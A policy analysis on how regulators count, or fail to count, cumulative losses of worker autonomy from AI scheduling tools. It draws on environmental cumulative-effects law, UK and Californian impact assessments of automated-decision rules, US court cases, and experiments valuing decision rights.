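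The example AI rule costs £40 per worker a year. At an illustrative £15 an hour, that equals 160 minutes of work, or about 44 seconds a day over 220 working days. Few workers or managers would notice 44 seconds, which is 0.15% of an eight-hour day. If officials applied the same 1% threshold to costs that they applied to the warehouse tools, the whole £400 million would disappear from the assessment.

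So regulators add up small time savings but screen out small losses of control, even if no official intended this. Minutes can be added together and valued at an hourly rate, whereas losses of control, like losses of skill, have no common unit, so adding them requires a judgement about how much each matters. That is a good reason to be cautious about the total, but not to record it as zero. A regulator could treat the two sides equally by adding up both or screening out both, but has no good reason to count the time savings and ignore the losses of control.

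### Keeping a running total

To measure a gradual loss, regulators need a fixed baseline. They choose a year, ideally before the technology spread widely, and record whether workers could then refuse or swap a shift, choose the order of their tasks, or get a manager to change a decision. If nobody kept such a record, old rotas, contracts and staff handbooks may contain part of it. Supervisors controlled workers' breaks long before software did, and a regulator who picks a year of unusual freedom will exaggerate the loss. Regulators therefore need to publish their reason for choosing the year.

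The analyst needs to use this historical baseline alongside the usual one, because the example rule may not restore most of the discretion that workers have lost since the starting year. This gives two figures, one for the effect of the new rule and one for the total change since that year. In the warehouse, the total change passes 1% with the third tool.

Officials can also assess a whole programme at once. They list the rules and deployments that affect the same group of people over the same period, whichever department or company is responsible, and estimate the combined effect. The 20 tools then count as a single loss of about 9.5%. The list should include whatever gives people more control, such as software that approves a nurse's shift swap at midnight, so that the total doesn't count only losses. The assessment should also extend beyond the ten-year window where there is evidence of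 later effects, and show the later years separately so that the decision maker can see how much the result depends on them.

Officials can test these estimates with repeated surveys. Suppose 60% of workers can get an unsuitable shift changed in the starting year, and the share falls in proportion to the loss of discretion. After 20 tools, it would be 54.3%. With 5,000 randomly chosen respondents in each survey, the margin of error on the change is about two percentage points, so officials would easily detect this fall. A single tool would lower the share by only 0.3 points, and detecting that would take about 200,000 respondents in each survey. A study of one tool may therefore find no significant effect even when the effect is real, while a modest survey repeated over the years can detect the total.

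The questions should stay the same from year to year and be about facts as far as possible. As people get used to a loss, their answers to "Did you get a shift changed in the last three months?" are less likely to change than their answers to "Are you happy with your rota?" Asking both would help officials tell whether people have got used to a loss or are no longer suffering it. Comparing new recruits with long-serving staff would also help, since the recruits may never have known anything else.

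Finally, officials set in advance the level of loss that triggers a review. If they choose a 5% fall from the starting year, the eleventh tool would trigger it. They should also decide beforehand what the review can lead to, such as a pause in approvals or a requirement to restore some choices. Part of the loss may be irreversible by the time the review begins, which is a reason to set the level low.

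### The environmental precedent

Environmental officials have used cumulative-effects assessment for decades, with mixed results. They add a project's effects to those of other past, present and foreseeable projects, because changes that are minor one by one can be serious together. In *Regulating the Risks of AI*, Kaminski treats American environmental review as one of four models for AI law and classes it as a form of democratic oversight. But Kaminski also warns that risk regulation works best on harms that are easy to quantify. Cumulative assessment shares this weakness, because officials can only add up effects that someone has counted.

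An English planning dispute shows the value of adding up small effects and how easily officials fail to do it. Ashdown Forest, a protected area in East Sussex, contains heathland that is vulnerable to nitrogen dioxide from traffic. Natural England, the government's conservation adviser, told councils that a plan would have no significant effect if it added fewer than 1,000 cars a day to a nearby road, or less than 1% to the traffic. Wealden council's plan added 950 cars a day to one road. The council assessed the effect as "neutral" and saw no need to consider other plans. Planners in a neighbouring area then screened out the effect of their own plan, which added 190 cars a day to the same road. Together the two plans would add 1,140 cars a day, which is above the 1,000-car threshold.

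In *Wealden v SSCLG* (2017), the High Court judge Jay held that Natural England's advice was plainly wrong, reasoning that the cars and the nitrogen dioxide are the same whether they come from one district or two. Officials also have to add up the effects at the first screening, because any they leave out then may never be considered again. Jay did not conclude that every trace counts. A million doses of nothing would not harm a rat, but a dose at 95% of the safety limit may do harm when another small dose follows it.

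The law already required officials to consider plans "in combination", yet they did not add two known numbers. The advice relied on the experience of those who grant permits that large numbers of projects rarely affect the same place at the same time, which Jay found anecdotal. When Wealden council drew up its own plan, it said it could not model its neighbours' plans because they were not far enough advanced. A regulator of AI would face the same difficulty with products that companies have not yet announced, and would need to update the total as companies release them. The nitrogen load near the centre of the forest also already exceeded what the habitats could withstand, so "neutral" meant little change from a damaged state.

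The United States has recently cut back cumulative assessment in environmental reviews, which the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) has governed since 1970. The White House Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) had included cumulative effects in the definition of "effects" in its *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations Revisions* (2022). After an order from President Trump, CEQ withdrew all its NEPA regulations, through an interim rule in February 2025 and a final rule in January 2026. The Supreme Court ruled in 2025 that NEPA does not require agencies to analyse the effects of other projects "separate in time, or separate in place", as the National Law Review reports. In February 2026 the Department of the Interior rescinded over 80% of its own NEPA regulations, including the requirement for cumulative analysis, according to the Sabin Center's *DOI Announces Major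 Rescission of NEPA Regulations*.

Other agencies have moved in the same direction. Harvard EELP's *Agencies Narrowed NEPA Requirements*, last updated in August 2026, describes new procedures that limit which effects agencies must analyse and bar them from doing new research to complete a review. Congress may go further. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to begin debate on a bill that would shorten environmental reviews and narrow access to the courts (Jones, 2026, *Senate Permitting Reform Bill Clears Hurdle*). Supporters say long reviews delay energy, transmission and mining projects. In a letter of 24 November, scholars of environmental and administrative law urged the House of Representatives to reject the bill (*The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, 2026).

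American lawmakers and officials have objected mainly to the delay and to making an agency answer for projects outside its control. These objections don't cast doubt on the sum of 950 and 190. Their retreat shows how easily a government can drop a duty to add up effects when the benefits of a faster decision are visible and the accumulated harm is not. Even under the older rules, NEPA never required agencies to choose the least harmful option, but Harvard EELP notes that reviews often influenced decisions by bringing out information about a project's design and alternatives.

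### Cost, attribution and arbitrary triggers

The time and money needed for cumulative assessment are a serious objection to it. According to the scholars' letter, the median American environmental impact statement took 2.2 years in 2024, even after a 28% improvement since 2020. If officials spent that long on every scheduling tool, each tool would change several times before they finished. They can avoid this by assessing the whole programme once and then updating the total. A yearly survey of 5,000 workers at £30 each, again an illustrative figure, would cost £150,000, or less than 0.04% of the yearly cost of the example rule. A full investigation would cost far more, but officials would need one only after the total passed the trigger level.

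Identifying which rule or product caused the loss is harder. If fewer workers can change their shifts, AI might be the reason, but so might a weak job market or a new owner. Comparing workplaces that adopted a tool early with similar ones that adopted it later, as Chen and Stratton did for coding tools, can separate some of these causes, but it will rarely isolate the effect of one tool among 20. Officials do not always need to know how much each cause contributed to establish that the total has fallen and that the next tool would lower it further.

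Regulators do need some way to divide responsibility when they decide who must act. In the Ashdown Forest case, the earlier plan's 950 cars used up 95% of the limit, and the later plan's 190 took the total over it. Stopping only the later plan would reward whoever moved first. Sharing the obligation in proportion would assign 83% of it to the earlier plan and 17% to the later one. With AI tools the shares would be rougher, since nobody can count discretion as exactly as cars, and a regulator might do better to set one requirement for all employers, such as the right to reconsideration in the example rule.

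Any trigger level is also somewhat arbitrary. Harm to a heath does not suddenly increase at the thousandth car, nor does harm to a worker at a loss of 5%. Jay acknowledged that a fixed threshold can be artificial but did not reject using one. Mid Sussex District Council understood the judgment to mean that councils could still use thresholds to rule out trivial effects, but it complained that the rules for assessing traffic had become unclear. A threshold is easier to defend when crossing it only starts a review than when it settles whether harm has occurred.

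Jay's example of an effect that officials could ignore was a plan adding 20 cars a day, because reaching the limit would take 50 such plans, which is unlikely. The same test could give a different answer for AI, since an employer might well receive 50 software updates in a couple of years. Paz warns that companies may split up or rebrand a system to stay below a regulatory limit. They gain less by doing so when officials count the pieces together, provided the officials can tell that the pieces affect the same workers.

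The survey's precision gives some guidance on how low to set the trigger. If 60% of workers could change a shift in the starting year, a 5% fall would be three percentage points, just outside the two-point margin of error with 5,000 respondents. A 2% fall would be 1.2 points, which chance alone would produce fairly often.

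## What happens to effects that have no price

A regulator whose survey shows a three-point fall in autonomy has measured the loss but has no price for it, so the assessment describes the loss only in words. In recent British and American assessments, officials acknowledge such effects, sometimes at length, but reach a total that would be the same if the effects were ten times larger.

### A British law on automated decisions

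The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the UK's limits on automated decisions. Previously, people had a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that had legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Act lets organisations make such decisions in more circumstances, provided they tell the person and offer a way to contest the decision and have a human intervene. Campaigners such as the Open Rights Group opposed the change because they thought it weakened people's protection.

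The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's official impact assessment, *Data (Use and Access) Act* (2024), estimates that the law as a whole will bring a net benefit of about £10.6 billion over ten years. The range runs from £3.2 billion to £20.1 billion, although one paragraph gives the upper end as £18.8 billion. To get the low figure, the department subtracted its highest estimate of costs, £3.27 billion, from its lowest estimate of benefits, £6.44 billion. To get the high figure, it subtracted its lowest estimate of costs from its highest estimate of benefits. The range therefore leaves out any uncertainty about effects that have no price.

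Most of the priced effects concern business. Firms save on compliance, especially if they use AI or do research, and the department expects them to become more productive as they use more data. The department covers effects on individuals in a chapter on "wider impacts", which it says fit neither the cost nor the benefit category.

That chapter draws on a list of harms from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data regulator, which separates physical harm, material harm such as financial loss, and non-material harm such as distress. The department notes that material harms are easier to monetise and that researchers are still investigating how to value data protection harms in general. It then lists six harms that AI systems can cause, including "denial of individual autonomy, recourse and rights", and explains that nobody may be directly accountable for what an AI system decides.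 The shop assistant who has nobody to tell about her Saturday shift is in this position.

The department argues that the old right was so unclear that organisations rarely applied it as intended, and it calls the reforms "pivotal" in addressing the risks of automated decisions. This may be correct, since a right that nobody understands gives people little control. But the chapter does not estimate how many more decisions organisations will automate, how many people will ask for human review, or how often that review will change the result. These figures don't require a price, and without them a reader cannot check whether the reforms leave people with more control or less.

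In one place, officials did put a figure on human review. Police forces previously had to inform a person when a computer alone made a decision with an adverse legal effect on them, so that the person could ask a human to reconsider it. The police objected that this could tip off a suspect whom software had matched to a watchlist. Under the Act they can instead have a human review the decision afterwards without telling the person at the time, if telling them would, for example, obstruct an investigation. The Home Office estimated the yearly cost as

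cases × share reviewed × hours per review × hourly wage = 900 × 0.9 × 0.25 × £20.66 ≈ £4,200

The 900 cases are three times the central estimate for London's Metropolitan Police. The cost over ten years is about £36,000 in present value, with a range from £500 to £177,800.

The person affected gets a review without having to ask for it, but does not hear about the decision in time to give the reviewer their side. The Home Office considers that the change still protects people's rights. Its cost estimate includes a quarter of an hour of the reviewer's time, which has a wage rate. It leaves out the loss of notice, as well as the possible benefits of the police using more automated systems, such as solving crimes and saving time.

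### What the independent check covered

The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), an independent body that scrutinises British impact assessments, rated the one for the Data (Use and Access) Bill "fit for purpose". According to a footnote in the RPC's *The Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2024), that rating depends only on the estimate of direct costs to business and the analysis of effects on small firms. A department could therefore leave out the effects on individuals and still get the top rating.

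The RPC validated an estimated yearly saving to business of £208.5 million. About nine-tenths of it, £188.8 million, came from a digital map of underground pipes and cables, which the same law gave a statutory basis. Most of the law's overall net benefit came from digital identity measures, which should make it easier to prove one's identity when buying a house or starting a job. The headline figures therefore provide very little evidence for or against automated decisions.

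The department assessed the measures as a package, so if a measure on automated decisions did more harm than good, the gains from pipes and identity checks would easily cover the loss and the package would still show a large surplus. The RPC observed that the department had compared only one package with doing nothing, and could have combined the measures into different options. It also asked for more discussion of the trade-off between loosening requirements on business and protecting privacy. These were suggestions for improvement, and the rating did not depend on them.

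Effects without a price may still have influenced the law. An earlier bill from the previous government would also have relaxed the rules on how organisations account for their use of data and on people's requests to see what an organisation holds about them. The new bill left those measures out, which reduced the savings for business. The RPC reports that the department attributed this to "implicit costs and policy risks" and asks it to explain them. Ministers can evidently give up priced savings for reasons that have no price, but later ministers cannot tell how much weight those reasons had unless someone writes them down.

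### California's rules and the value of avoided cybercrime

California's 2025 rules on automated decisions tighten protection where the British law loosened it, and their projected benefits also far exceed their costs. They require some businesses to audit their cybersecurity and assess privacy risks. Businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions must also tell people about it and, in many cases, let them opt out. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, the rules will cost $4.8 billion over ten years and bring benefits of $282 billion.

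The whole $282 billion comes from reduced cybercrime. The agency mentions that consumers will gain transparency and control over their personal information, but counts neither in the total. The benefit from avoided cybercrime could shrink by 98% and still exceed the cost of the rules.

The expected benefit might well shrink. The agency expects it to rise from $1 billion in 2028 to $111 billion in 2037, or about 69% a year. Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024) had earlier estimated the effects of a draft of the rules for the agency in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, which gives some idea of how such figures arise. The only evidence they found on how cybercrime losses vary with business size was an IBM report, in which a data breach cost larger firms about 1.5 times as much as smaller ones. They assumed the same ratio for seven types of cybercrime. They also could not separate the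 effect of the audits from that of the risk assessments.

Forecasts ordinarily require such compromises, and Behnke and colleagues state theirs openly. But they made no similar assumptions about control, even though they had a count of the people affected, 39.1 million Californians. They wrote that the vast majority of the benefits could not be quantified, and described over several pages how people would learn about automated decisions, see how a business had used the technology and opt out.

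Behnke and colleagues expected the rules to save consumers time in exercising their privacy rights. They described this benefit, among others, without putting a dollar value on it, although time has a standard price. If each Californian saved ten minutes a year, the total would be 6.5 million hours, or about $130 million at an illustrative $20 an hour. Transport officials routinely make this kind of calculation. The result would still value time and not control, but it shows that some effects have no dollar value only because nobody tried to estimate one.

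Leaving control out of the total can also distort the choice between versions of a rule. Suppose the Californian agency had deleted the provisions on automated decisions and kept the audits and risk assessments. Businesses would have paid less, and the $282 billion benefit would have stayed the same because it depends on cybercrime, so the weaker rule would have shown a higher net benefit. An official seeking the highest net benefit would therefore have had a reason to remove the part that protects autonomy.

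The agency did not do that. It described the unquantified benefits on its form as much more significant than the costs, but gave no evidence for readers to judge this by. Californians got more control over automated decisions, but the large estimate published with that change was for something else. The British department's priced gains came mostly from pipes, identity checks and lighter burdens on business, and were presented alongside looser limits on those decisions. People's control over decisions could not have turned the surplus into a deficit in either place, so a favourable total is poor evidence of whether a rule is good or bad for autonomy.

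### How often important benefits stay unpriced

Two assessments could be unusual. *The Problem of Unquantified Benefits* (Sinden, 2019) gives a broader picture by examining 45 cost-benefit analyses of major rules that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued between 2002 and 2015. Sinden, a law professor, chose the EPA because many people regard it as the American agency with the most expertise in cost-benefit analysis.

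| EPA analyses in Sinden's survey | Number |
|---|---|
| All analyses | 45 |
| Left several kinds of benefit without a price | 45 |
| Described missing benefits as important, significant or substantial, at least potentially | 36 |
| Priced benefits fell short of costs, or might have | 15 |
| Of those 15, described missing benefits as important, significant or substantial | 8 |
| Of those 8, included a breakeven analysis | 3 |

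The eight analyses near the bottom matter most, because their priced figures suggested that the rule might not be worth its cost, while the EPA believed it had left out an important benefit. American guidance recommends a breakeven analysis in such cases, to calculate how large the missing benefit would have to be to justify the rule, but the EPA did one in only three of the eight.

Sinden relied on the EPA's own descriptions, and an agency that wants to defend an expensive rule has a motive to call the missing benefits important. In nine of the 36 cases, the EPA also hedged with words such as "potentially". The survey therefore shows how often the agency believed, or wanted to appear to believe, that its total was seriously incomplete, but not how large the missing benefits were.

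Sinden cites two other counts with similar results. Masur and Posner studied 106 major regulations from various American agencies and found that only two came with fully quantified costs and benefits. A review of the European Commission's first 70 impact assessments found that officials had monetised at least some benefits in only 28% of them.

Sinden found no case in which the EPA described a benefit as too intangible to price. The agency blamed missing data, inadequate methods or a lack of time and money, citing time and money in more than two-thirds of the analyses. Autonomy may differ from health and ecosystems here, since researchers agree less on how to define it than on what a heart attack is. American guidance cites privacy protection as something that may be too difficult to quantify with current methods. Still, if most unpriced effects in environmental assessments result from missing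 data and small budgets, officials should check whether the same is true of autonomy before concluding that it can never be measured.

Sinden uses the term "false formality" for subtracting complete costs from incomplete benefits and treating the answer as the net benefit. She found this in the government's annual reports to Congress and in academic studies that rank rules by their net benefits. Both usually mention the missing effects a few pages away from the total, so a reader who sees only the total cannot tell that it might have been much higher.

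Sinden also found that a single benefit supported most of the EPA's air pollution rules. For 15 of the 33 rules under the Clean Air Act, the agency put a price only on the health benefits of reducing fine particles, though it expected each rule to reduce other pollutants as well. In four more, fine particles made up at least 99% of the priced benefits. Rules against toxic chemicals therefore often passed the test because the same equipment also removed particles. California's opt-out provisions passed in a similar way, alongside the benefits of avoided cybercrime.

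### When an agency stops using a price it has

In January 2026 the EPA announced, in an analysis published with a rule on gas turbines, that it would no longer put a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. The agency would still count the tons of pollution, but would not convert them into illness, deaths or money until it had more confidence in its models. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) dates the change to 12 January.

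The EPA gave several reasons, and Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* quotes and disputes each one. The agency said its earlier figures had given the public a false sense of precision, especially when it published one number instead of a range. It doubted that reducing particles brings much benefit where the air already meets the national standard. It also objected that reductions in particles and ozone had accounted for most of the priced benefits, even for rules aimed at other pollutants.

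Resources for the Future, a research institute, replies that the EPA had published ranges for its estimates and tests of its assumptions for decades, under both parties and with repeated outside review. The national standard is a policy choice, not a level below which air is harmless, and most of the evidence shows that risk keeps falling as pollution drops below it. When a rule also reduces pollutants it does not target, a person who avoids a heart attack as a result is as well off as if the rule had targeted them.

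The EPA has a point about false precision. When it tightened the particulate standard in 2024, it promised in a press release up to $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent, which was the top of the range. The obvious remedy is to publish the whole range, and the agency's own guidelines recommend giving a range along with a central estimate.

The agency treated uncertainty about costs differently from uncertainty about health benefits. Resources for the Future counted only six lines on cost uncertainty in the turbine analysis. To estimate how many turbines the rule would affect, EPA (2026) assumed that future construction would resemble that of 2020 to 2024, when companies built 221 turbines of the relevant kind. It acknowledged that this period might not be representative and that demand from data centres was rising, but used the data because they were the best available. By the same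 reasoning, it could have kept its best estimate of the health benefits.

Lisa Robinson, a specialist in cost-benefit analysis at Harvard, makes the general argument against the change in *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution*. To value cleaner air, analysts trace how emissions change the pollution people breathe, how that changes their risk of illness and death, and how much people would pay to reduce the risk. Robinson points out that if the EPA stops after the first step, readers can learn almost nothing about health from a figure in tons. Omitting the later steps also gives the false impression that the benefits are zero.

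Robinson illustrates this with the 2024 particulate standard. In its central estimates for 2032, the EPA put the cost at about $590 million and the benefits at over $22 billion, including at least 2,000 deaths avoided. The uncertainty is large in absolute terms, but even if the true benefits were 90% lower, they would still be almost four times the cost. If the EPA had put no figure on the benefits, the same standard would have appeared as a loss of $590 million.

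Regulators can apply only part of this argument to autonomy. A count of human reviews, like a figure in tons, is only a first step, and an unknown effect still should not count as zero. But decades of research make it very unlikely that cleaner air has no health benefit, while for some AI tools the direction of the effect on autonomy is uncertain. The Norwegian doctors lost no measurable skill, and students who got hints from a chatbot did no worse on their exam. For such tools, the estimate might range from a loss to a gain. Reporting that range is still more useful than leaving the effect out, because the decision maker can see that the direction is uncertain and ask what evidence would settle it.

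The EPA had earlier reversed a result by describing benefits in words instead of pricing them. In 2017 it reassessed a wetlands protection rule that the new administration wanted to repeal. The wetlands had not changed, but the agency reclassified benefits that it had previously quantified, now calling them unquantifiable. This cut its estimate of the rule's benefits by 85% to 90%, as Sinden recounts, and the priced benefits no longer exceeded the costs.

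### When a blank survives in court

American courts can overturn a regulation if the agency did not reason properly, so an agency may have to defend in court how it treated an effect that has no price. The presidential orders that require cost-benefit analysis do not themselves give anyone a right to sue. Judges look instead at what the statute behind the rule tells the agency to consider, and at whether the agency was "arbitrary and capricious", for instance by ignoring an important part of the problem.

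In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court reviewed the EPA's decision to regulate mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants, at an estimated cost of $9.6 billion a year. The EPA had priced only one health benefit of reducing mercury, which was the avoided IQ loss in children whose mothers ate recreationally caught fish while pregnant. It valued this benefit at $4 million to $6 million a year. It valued the reduction in fine particles from the same equipment at another $37 billion to $90 billion a year.

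The statute allowed the EPA to regulate if it found this "appropriate and necessary", and the agency had argued that it could decide this without considering cost. The Court ruled against the EPA by five votes to four. But it did not require the agency to give every advantage and disadvantage a monetary value, and it let the agency decide how to take cost into account. The Court also left open whether the benefits of reducing fine particles could count.

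Justice Scalia's majority opinion also defined cost broadly. He wrote that cost includes more than the expense of compliance, since "any disadvantage could be termed a cost". On that reading, if a rule made the nurse wait until Monday for her shift swap, her loss of control would be a cost that the agency might have to consider, even if it had no price.

The EPA's later decisions on mercury show how much the weight given to unpriced effects can depend on who is in office, even when the effects stay much the same. In 2016 the agency considered the cost and again found the regulation appropriate. In 2020, under a new administration, it compared the billions of dollars in costs with the few million dollars in priced mercury benefits, gave the unpriced benefits little weight, and reversed its finding. In 2023, under another administration, it gave the unpriced benefits considerable weight and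 restored the finding.

A later case treated privacy, which also has no market price, as a cost of regulation. The federal fisheries agency had required charter fishing boats in the Gulf of Mexico to carry a device that reported their position around the clock, even when nobody was fishing. In *Mexican Gulf Fishing Company v. US Department of Commerce* (2023), the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit set the requirement aside, first because the statute did not authorise such tracking. The court also found that the agency had failed to answer the boat owners' privacy objections and had not reasonably weighed the costs, including the loss of privacy, against rather speculative benefits. It did not require the owners to put a dollar figure on their privacy.

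The same court was less tolerant of unquantified effects in *Chamber of Commerce v. SEC* (2023). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, had required companies to disclose more about buying back their own shares. It said it could not quantify most of the rule's economic effects because it lacked the data. During the consultation, business groups had told the SEC that data existed and suggested ways to use them. The court held that the SEC had acted arbitrarily because it had neither responded properly to these suggestions nor substantiated the rule's benefits. The judges gave the SEC 30 days to correct these faults and struck the rule down when it failed to do so.

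The SEC's difficulty was that it had not addressed a proposed method for measuring the effects. Where no workable method exists, courts have accepted a written description instead of figures. In *Investment Company Institute v. CFTC* (2013), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a rule on investment funds whose benefits the regulator had described but not quantified, and said that the law does not require agencies "to measure the immeasurable".

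An agency's decision to leave an effect unpriced is therefore most likely to survive a legal challenge if the agency names the effect, explains why it has no figure, responds to any data or methods that people submit, and gives reasons for its decision. Suppose an American agency adopted the example rule and described its effect on workers' control only in words. Employers would sue, pointing to the rule's large cost and the lack of a figure for its benefit. The agency could defend itself by describing what workers lose when nobody can change a decision and explaining why that loss has no accepted price. Its defence would be much weaker if employers had submitted a workable survey method during the consultation and the agency had never mentioned it.

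Workers could use the same principle. If an agency proposed to repeal the rule, a trade union could submit its own survey showing how many members had changed a shift by asking a human. The agency could reject the survey, but it would have to explain why, and it would be risky to say only that the effect on workers was unquantifiable.

Leaving an effect unpriced sometimes has no legal consequences. Congress told the EPA to set national air quality standards at the level that protects public health, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that the agency may not consider cost in doing so. The estimates of $590 million and $22 billion for the particulate standard informed the public, but the EPA could not legally use them to set the standard. *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule* (King, 2026) reports that the appeals court in Washington left that standard in place in June 2026,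 rejecting arguments that the EPA had lacked the power to issue it. UK courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament because its impact assessment was thin, so the only remedy for the missing figures in the data law's assessment is political.

The people who lose from a blank may also never get to court. States and companies brought the mercury case, boat owners the tracking case and business groups the case on share buybacks, and all of them faced costs large enough to justify hiring lawyers. Public interest groups sometimes act for people whose individual losses are small, as when the Environmental Defense Fund and three other organisations petitioned the EPA to reconsider and strengthen its turbine rule. But a warehouse worker who loses 0.5% of her discretion to a new scheduling tool has little reason to sue, and may be unable to prove any injury to a judge. Judges are therefore more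 likely to examine a blank that hides a cost to a few firms than one that hides a small loss to millions of people.

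## Estimating a monetary value for autonomy

An official can fill such a blank by estimating the value of control in one of four ways. She can observe what people in experiments give up to make their own decisions, ask people what a right is worth to them, infer a value from data on life satisfaction, or use the weight that health and care researchers already give to control. Each method can produce a figure for the example rule, but only with assumptions about how much difference the rule would make.

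### What people pay to decide for themselves

People usually have a practical reason to make their own choices, because they know what they want better than anyone else does. To test whether they also value choosing for its own sake, experimenters have to remove that advantage and see whether people still pay to choose.

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) used a game about running a project. A principal starts with the right to run the project and can hand that right to an agent. Whoever holds the right picks one of two versions of the project and decides how much effort to pay for. More effort makes success more likely. The principal states the lowest effort by the agent at which she would hand over the right. At that level, keeping the right and handing it over must be equally attractive to her.

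Each option also amounts to a gamble with known odds and payoffs. Later in the session, Bartling and colleagues showed the principals the same two gambles without mentioning projects or agents. They asked for the certainty equivalent of each, which is the sure sum a person finds just as good as the gamble. If being in charge has a value of its own, then

certainty equivalent of keeping + value of being in charge = certainty equivalent of delegating

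On average, the principals valued the delegation gambles 16.7% more than the control gambles, so they had been giving up money to stay in charge, and they gave up more when the stakes were higher. But the person in charge of the project also affected the agent's earnings, so some principals may have been paying for power over someone else, which a shop assistant who wants her Saturday off isn't seeking.

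Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, removed this element by letting people bet on a quiz. Participants estimated their chance of answering one question correctly and a partner's chance of answering a different one, then chose which of the two answers to bet on. Based on those estimates, participants would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of decisions if they only wanted money, but they did so in 64.9%. The average participant gave up 8% to 15% of expected earnings. In the 2012 version of the study, where each winning bet paid $20, Owens and colleagues estimated this amount at $0.62 to $1.19. The most common premium was zero, so a minority of participants accounted for much of the average.

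The simplest design is also the most recent. In 2026, Freundt, Herz and Kopp, in *Choosing (not) to choose*, first adjusted two lotteries for each of 1,422 people until the person had no preference between them. They then offered each person a series of prices for making the choice herself instead of leaving it to a stranger. Her utility is

V = U + d − p if she chooses, and V = U if the stranger does

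where U is the value of either lottery, p is the price and d is whatever she gets from choosing. Since U is the same in both cases, the highest price she accepts equals d.

On average, participants would pay 5% of the lottery's expected value to choose. This average combines the 53.8% who would pay to choose, offering 14% on average, with the 27.1% who would pay 9% on average to avoid choosing. The median was 12 points on a lottery worth 1,350, or about 0.9%. The mean is the right figure for a cost-benefit total because it reflects everyone's gains and losses, but a minister should know that the typical person would pay very little. The average premium was also less than 7p, so extrapolating to people's working lives takes some faith.

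### When the other decider is a machine

The premium also depends on who or what would decide instead, which matters for AI. When Freundt and colleagues repeated their experiment with a coin toss in place of the stranger, the average premium fell by half. *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) compared AI and human agents in paid experiments on hiring and forecasting. Participants delegated too little to both, even after learning that the agents outperformed them, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. The paper concludes that reluctance to use algorithms may come less from distrust of AI than from a general wish to decide for oneself.

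This complicates the case for the example rule, which replaces a machine's decision with a manager's rather than the worker's. Someone who resents being overruled by a person more than by a program might gain little from it. But a manager can listen to reasons, whereas the strangers in the lottery experiment had made their choices in advance, so nobody could argue with them.

Other studies suggest that people want something between full control and none. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) let people negotiate with help from an AI that either advised them or acted for them. Many preferred the adviser although it took more mental effort, and some said they wanted to stay in control. They had not been told how well the AI negotiated, though, so caution about an unknown product could explain part of this preference. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed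 289 American adults and found that they often wanted AI to do most of a task while they kept the final say. They were more willing to hand over travel and communication than health or professional tasks. A premium estimated from lotteries could therefore be too low for decisions about work.

The survey method can also change the estimate. Dykstra, Exley and colleagues (2025) offered people a menu of investments and found that those who first had to consider their choice were more willing to let someone else make it. Asking workers to think through a difficult rota first may therefore produce a lower value for autonomy than simply asking whether they want a say.

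To apply these results to the example rule, suppose that software makes ten decisions a year that matter to a worker, and that the outcome she wants is worth £50 each time. That puts £500 a year at stake. For the low premium, take 2.5%, about what people paid when a coin was the alternative, and for the high one take Bartling and colleagues' 16.7%. The rule gives her a right to ask, which is less than a right to decide. If managers change one decision in four, as assumed earlier, she might be said to hold a quarter of the decision. Her control is then worth between

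£500 × 0.025 × 0.25 ≈ £3 and £500 × 0.167 × 0.25 ≈ £21 a year.

The practical benefit of better shifts is additional but small. At £50 each, 50,000 changed decisions a year are worth £2.5 million, or 25p per worker.

### Paying for a right or selling it

Surveys can ask about the right itself. An analyst can ask for a worker's willingness to pay (WTP), the most she would give up to have the right, or her willingness to accept (WTA), the least she would take to do without it. If y is her income and u her wellbeing, the two amounts satisfy

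u(y − WTP, with the right) = u(y, without it)

u(y + WTA, without it) = u(y, with the right)

Willingness to pay (WTP) assumes that a person starts without the right, and willingness to accept (WTA) assumes that she starts with it. The two sums should be nearly the same for a cheap product with close substitutes. The economist Michael Hanemann showed in 1991 that they can differ widely when a good has no close substitute. WTP is also limited by what a person can afford, but WTA is not. People tend to dislike losing something more than they like gaining it, which widens the gap further.

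Angela Winegar and Cass Sunstein surveyed 2,416 Americans for *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?* (2019). The median respondent would pay $5 a month to keep personal data private but wanted $80 a month to give access to it, a ratio of 16 to 1. Studies of other goods often find a ratio of about 2 to 1. Winegar and Sunstein consider both figures highly unreliable guides to people's welfare, because respondents know little about what happens to their data and are subject to behavioural biases.

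An analyst still has to choose between asking a worker what she would pay for human reconsideration (WTP) and asking what she would accept to give it up (WTA). The choice depends partly on who holds the right. WTP fits if the employer is entitled to automate and the worker has to buy her way out, while WTA fits if the worker is entitled to human reconsideration and can sell it. The British law of 2025 loosened a protection people already had, which points to WTA. The example rule creates a new right, which points to WTP unless workers could take a complaint to a supervisor before the software arrived. In that case the rule restores something they lost, and WTA is the better measure. Better data cannot settle who holds the right, so the analyst has to state her assumption and preferably give both figures.

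Willingness to pay (WTP) also depends on income, so it can understate how much poorly paid people value autonomy. A warehouse worker who offers £1 a month for a say in her shifts may care about it more than a manager who offers £10, but officials who add up these offers give the manager's wishes ten times the weight.

No survey figure for privacy applies directly to shift decisions, but the ratios suggest how widely estimates could vary. Suppose the average worker would pay £1 a month, or £12 a year, for the right to reconsideration. To give it up, she would want £24 a year at the usual ratio of 2 to 1, or £192 at the privacy ratio of 16 to 1.

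A choice experiment would be better than a direct question. Researchers show workers pairs of jobs that differ in pay, hours and whether a human can change the rota, then infer from many choices how much pay people would give up for the right to have a human change it. Even this method is poorly suited to such small sums. Someone who works 1,500 hours a year loses £15 if paid a penny less per hour, and few respondents will weigh a penny carefully.

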